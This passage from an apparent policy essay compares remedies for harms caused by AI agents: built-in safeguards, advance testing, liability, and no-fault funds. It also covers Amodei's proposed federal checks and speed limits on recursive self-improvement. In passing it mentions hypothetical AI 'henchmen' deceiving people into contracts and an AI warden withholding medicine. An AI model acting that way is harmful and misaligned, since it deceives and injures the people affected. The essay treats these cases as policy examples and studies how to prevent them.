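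A bigger difficulty is that a legal duty does not change how an agent behaves. The agent has no savings to lose, and only people can retrain it or switch it off. Its duties would mainly be a standard for judging the people behind it, and a simpler standard may be enough. One version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine takes the Fictive Approach, so it would help victims without giving the agent any duties. He also thinks employer-style liability fits AI less well than negligence does. So a legislature could require built-in protection and still decide that agents should have no duties.

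### Five ways to fill the gap

The table compares built-in protection with four alternatives. Its last column gives what somebody has to know before the harm occurs.

| Remedy | Fast action | Scattered victims | Irreversible harm | Knowledge needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in protection | Works at the agent's speed | Needs no complaint, but the agent has to recognize who is at risk | Can prevent it | The agent must know whom an action affects and what counts as harm |
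| Advance testing or licensing | Works before launch, not afterwards | Needs no complaint | Can keep a dangerous agent out of use | The tester must know which failures to look for |
| Limits in outside systems | Can work at the agent's speed | Needs no complaint, but each system sees only part of the activity | Can block or delay an action | The system's owner must know a measurable sign of danger |
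| Stronger liability | Works only by influencing decisions before launch | Weak unless someone can sue for the whole group | Works only as a threat | The company must foresee the harm and expect to pay |
| No-fault fund | Pays after the harm | Strong if the fund can find the victims | Pays money only | The fund must know which injuries to cover and whom to charge |

Each remedy could have helped with the false debt notices if the person applying it had known the relevant fact. A tester would have needed to try the system on two people with the same name and birth year. An email provider could have slowed a batch of 40,000 payment demands without knowing whether any were true.

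Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, recommend identifying the harm precisely and then the actor best placed to prevent it. They list seven kinds of actor, from chip manufacturers to end users, and warn that rules are blunter the closer they are aimed to the chip manufacturers. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of one such rule, under which chips would run only certified law-following agents. This could stop a dangerous agent anywhere, as long as running it required one of those chips, but it could also stop a harmless agent whose maker couldn't afford certification.

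They also suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with other agents that lack proof of law-following, and that people could cancel contracts that an AI henchman had persuaded them to sign. Unlike refusal, which happens before a deal, cancellation requires the victim to discover the deception first.

### Amodei's proposals for checks in advance

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a federal law based largely on advance checks. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model (one of the most advanced) or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and the government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The government would have to follow a defined administrative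 process to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company.

The other two proposals would slow development. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. For example, it could make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry, though Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

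Mandatory testing would focus on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks, according to Stanton. This testing might have revealed the danger of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it would probably not have caught the false debt notices, which came from an ordinary business task and a bad way of matching names.

The proposals also address the speed of AI development, while the argument about courts concerns how fast an AI acts. Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello. Slower development would give legislators and testers more time between models, but a released agent could still take 2 million actions a day.

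*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. According to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but one scholar told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed.

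### No-fault compensation funds

A no-fault fund pays injured people whether or not anyone was careless. New Zealand has had one for accidental injuries since 1974, and people with covered injuries generally cannot sue for compensation. The United States created a smaller program in 1986 for people injured by certain vaccines. A tax on each dose funds the program, at 75 cents for each disease the dose protects against. If an injury listed in the program's table appears within a set time after vaccination, the vaccine is presumed to be the cause.

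A similar fund for AI agents would spare the retired teacher the work of finding out whether the agency, the vendor or the developer was at fault. The teacher would still have to realize the bill was false, unless the fund used the agency's records to send refunds automatically. The fund's managers would also have to decide in advance which losses to cover. That is easier for vaccines, which have a fairly short list of known serious side effects, than for agents that can overcharge people, leak their medical records or delete their files.

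How the fund raises its money determines whether it also prevents harm. Suppose agents cause an average of $80,000 of harm for every 2 million actions, so the fund charges every operator 4 cents per action. An operator whose agents take 2 million actions a day then adds a safeguard that cuts its daily harm to $800. If it still pays the average charge, it saves almost nothing. If the charge depends on each operator's own record, its bill falls from $80,000 to $800 a day. But that record includes only discovered harm, so the operator could also lower its bill by hiding its mistakes.

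### How the remedies support one another

Legislators can use more than one of these remedies. After-the-fact penalties can enforce a design rule, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out. For example, American law requires new buildings open to the public to be accessible to people with disabilities, and an owner who ignores this can face damages and fines.

A penalty for a missing safeguard also works without a victim bringing a claim, which ordinary liability requires. Suppose inspectors examine one in ten collection agencies each year and impose a $500,000 fine on any that lacks a check for shared names. An agency without the check faces an expected fine of $50,000 a year, so if it cares only about money, it will pay for any check that costs less than that, even if no recipient of a false notice ever complains.

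O'Keefe and colleagues give examples of how legislators could write such rules. A developer might have to take reasonable care to make its agent follow the law, and a company that deployed a lawless agent could be strictly liable. They think advance requirements suit developers better than ordinary users, because developers are few and can more easily afford the cost.

Liability can also spread good designs. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages, or personal liability for executives, when a developer omits a safety precaution that a comparable developer used and the omission is a plausible cause of a catastrophe. The same reasoning would work for smaller harms. In the earlier example, a vendor with a one-in-ten chance of paying for $10 million of harm would not spend $2 million on testing. If a court tripled the damages because a rival had done the tests, the vendor's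 expected cost would rise from $1 million to $3 million, and testing would be worthwhile. However, developers might agree, openly or not, not to be the first to adopt an expensive precaution.

Built-in protection can also help courts and regulators. If it cuts an agent system's mistakes from 2,000 to 20 a day, investigators have far fewer cases to examine. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the government would have less reason to search people's private affairs if it could trust their agents to obey the law.

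Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also override state AI laws, so whether victims gained overall would depend on how much state protection they lost.

### Learning from real disputes

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that many legal scholars prefer after-the-fact rules. Legislators who write a rule in advance have to guess which harms will occur and how to prevent them. A judge examines a real injury and hears both sides, and later courts can refine the rule when the facts differ.

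Early guesses about technology often need correction. The first market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger in the Flash Crash, and regulators had to lower its threshold. Curl and Rozenshtein report that Colorado passed a law against discrimination by automated systems in 2024 and then delayed it until at least June 2026. They also note that researchers have produced at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which no system can satisfy at the same time. If a legislature wrote the wrong definition into law, companies would have to build it into every agent.

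In 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote that detailed AI regulation might be premature, partly because people knew little about AI safety. He still thinks this understanding is at an early stage, so an early rule is about as likely to be wrong now as it was then. But he now supports regulating in advance because he thinks waiting has become more dangerous.

Courts can learn only from the disputes that reach them. People rarely sue over small losses, and a settlement, such as the one in the Character Technologies case, leaves no ruling on who was at fault. Courts also learn slowly. If a case takes three years to reach trial, a company that releases a new model every six months will have released six by then. Judges also guess wrong, as Judge Chesney did in the Ninth Circuit's view.

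How much the weakness of after-the-fact law matters depends on whether the harm in the first few cases can be undone. An agency whose AI agent sends false bills can repay the money once a court has worked out the right rule, but if an AI warden withholds medicine, the rule comes too late to help the first prisoner.

Early rules can also leave lawmakers room to learn. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These rules produce information without fixing how a company must design its agents, and legislators can compare the results in the three states unless Congress overrides the laws first. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise want to start with a minimal policy that prevents some of the worst outcomes, and let courts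 and legislatures repair its flaws later. A legislature could also make an early rule expire after a few years, so that legislators would have to look at the evidence before renewing it.
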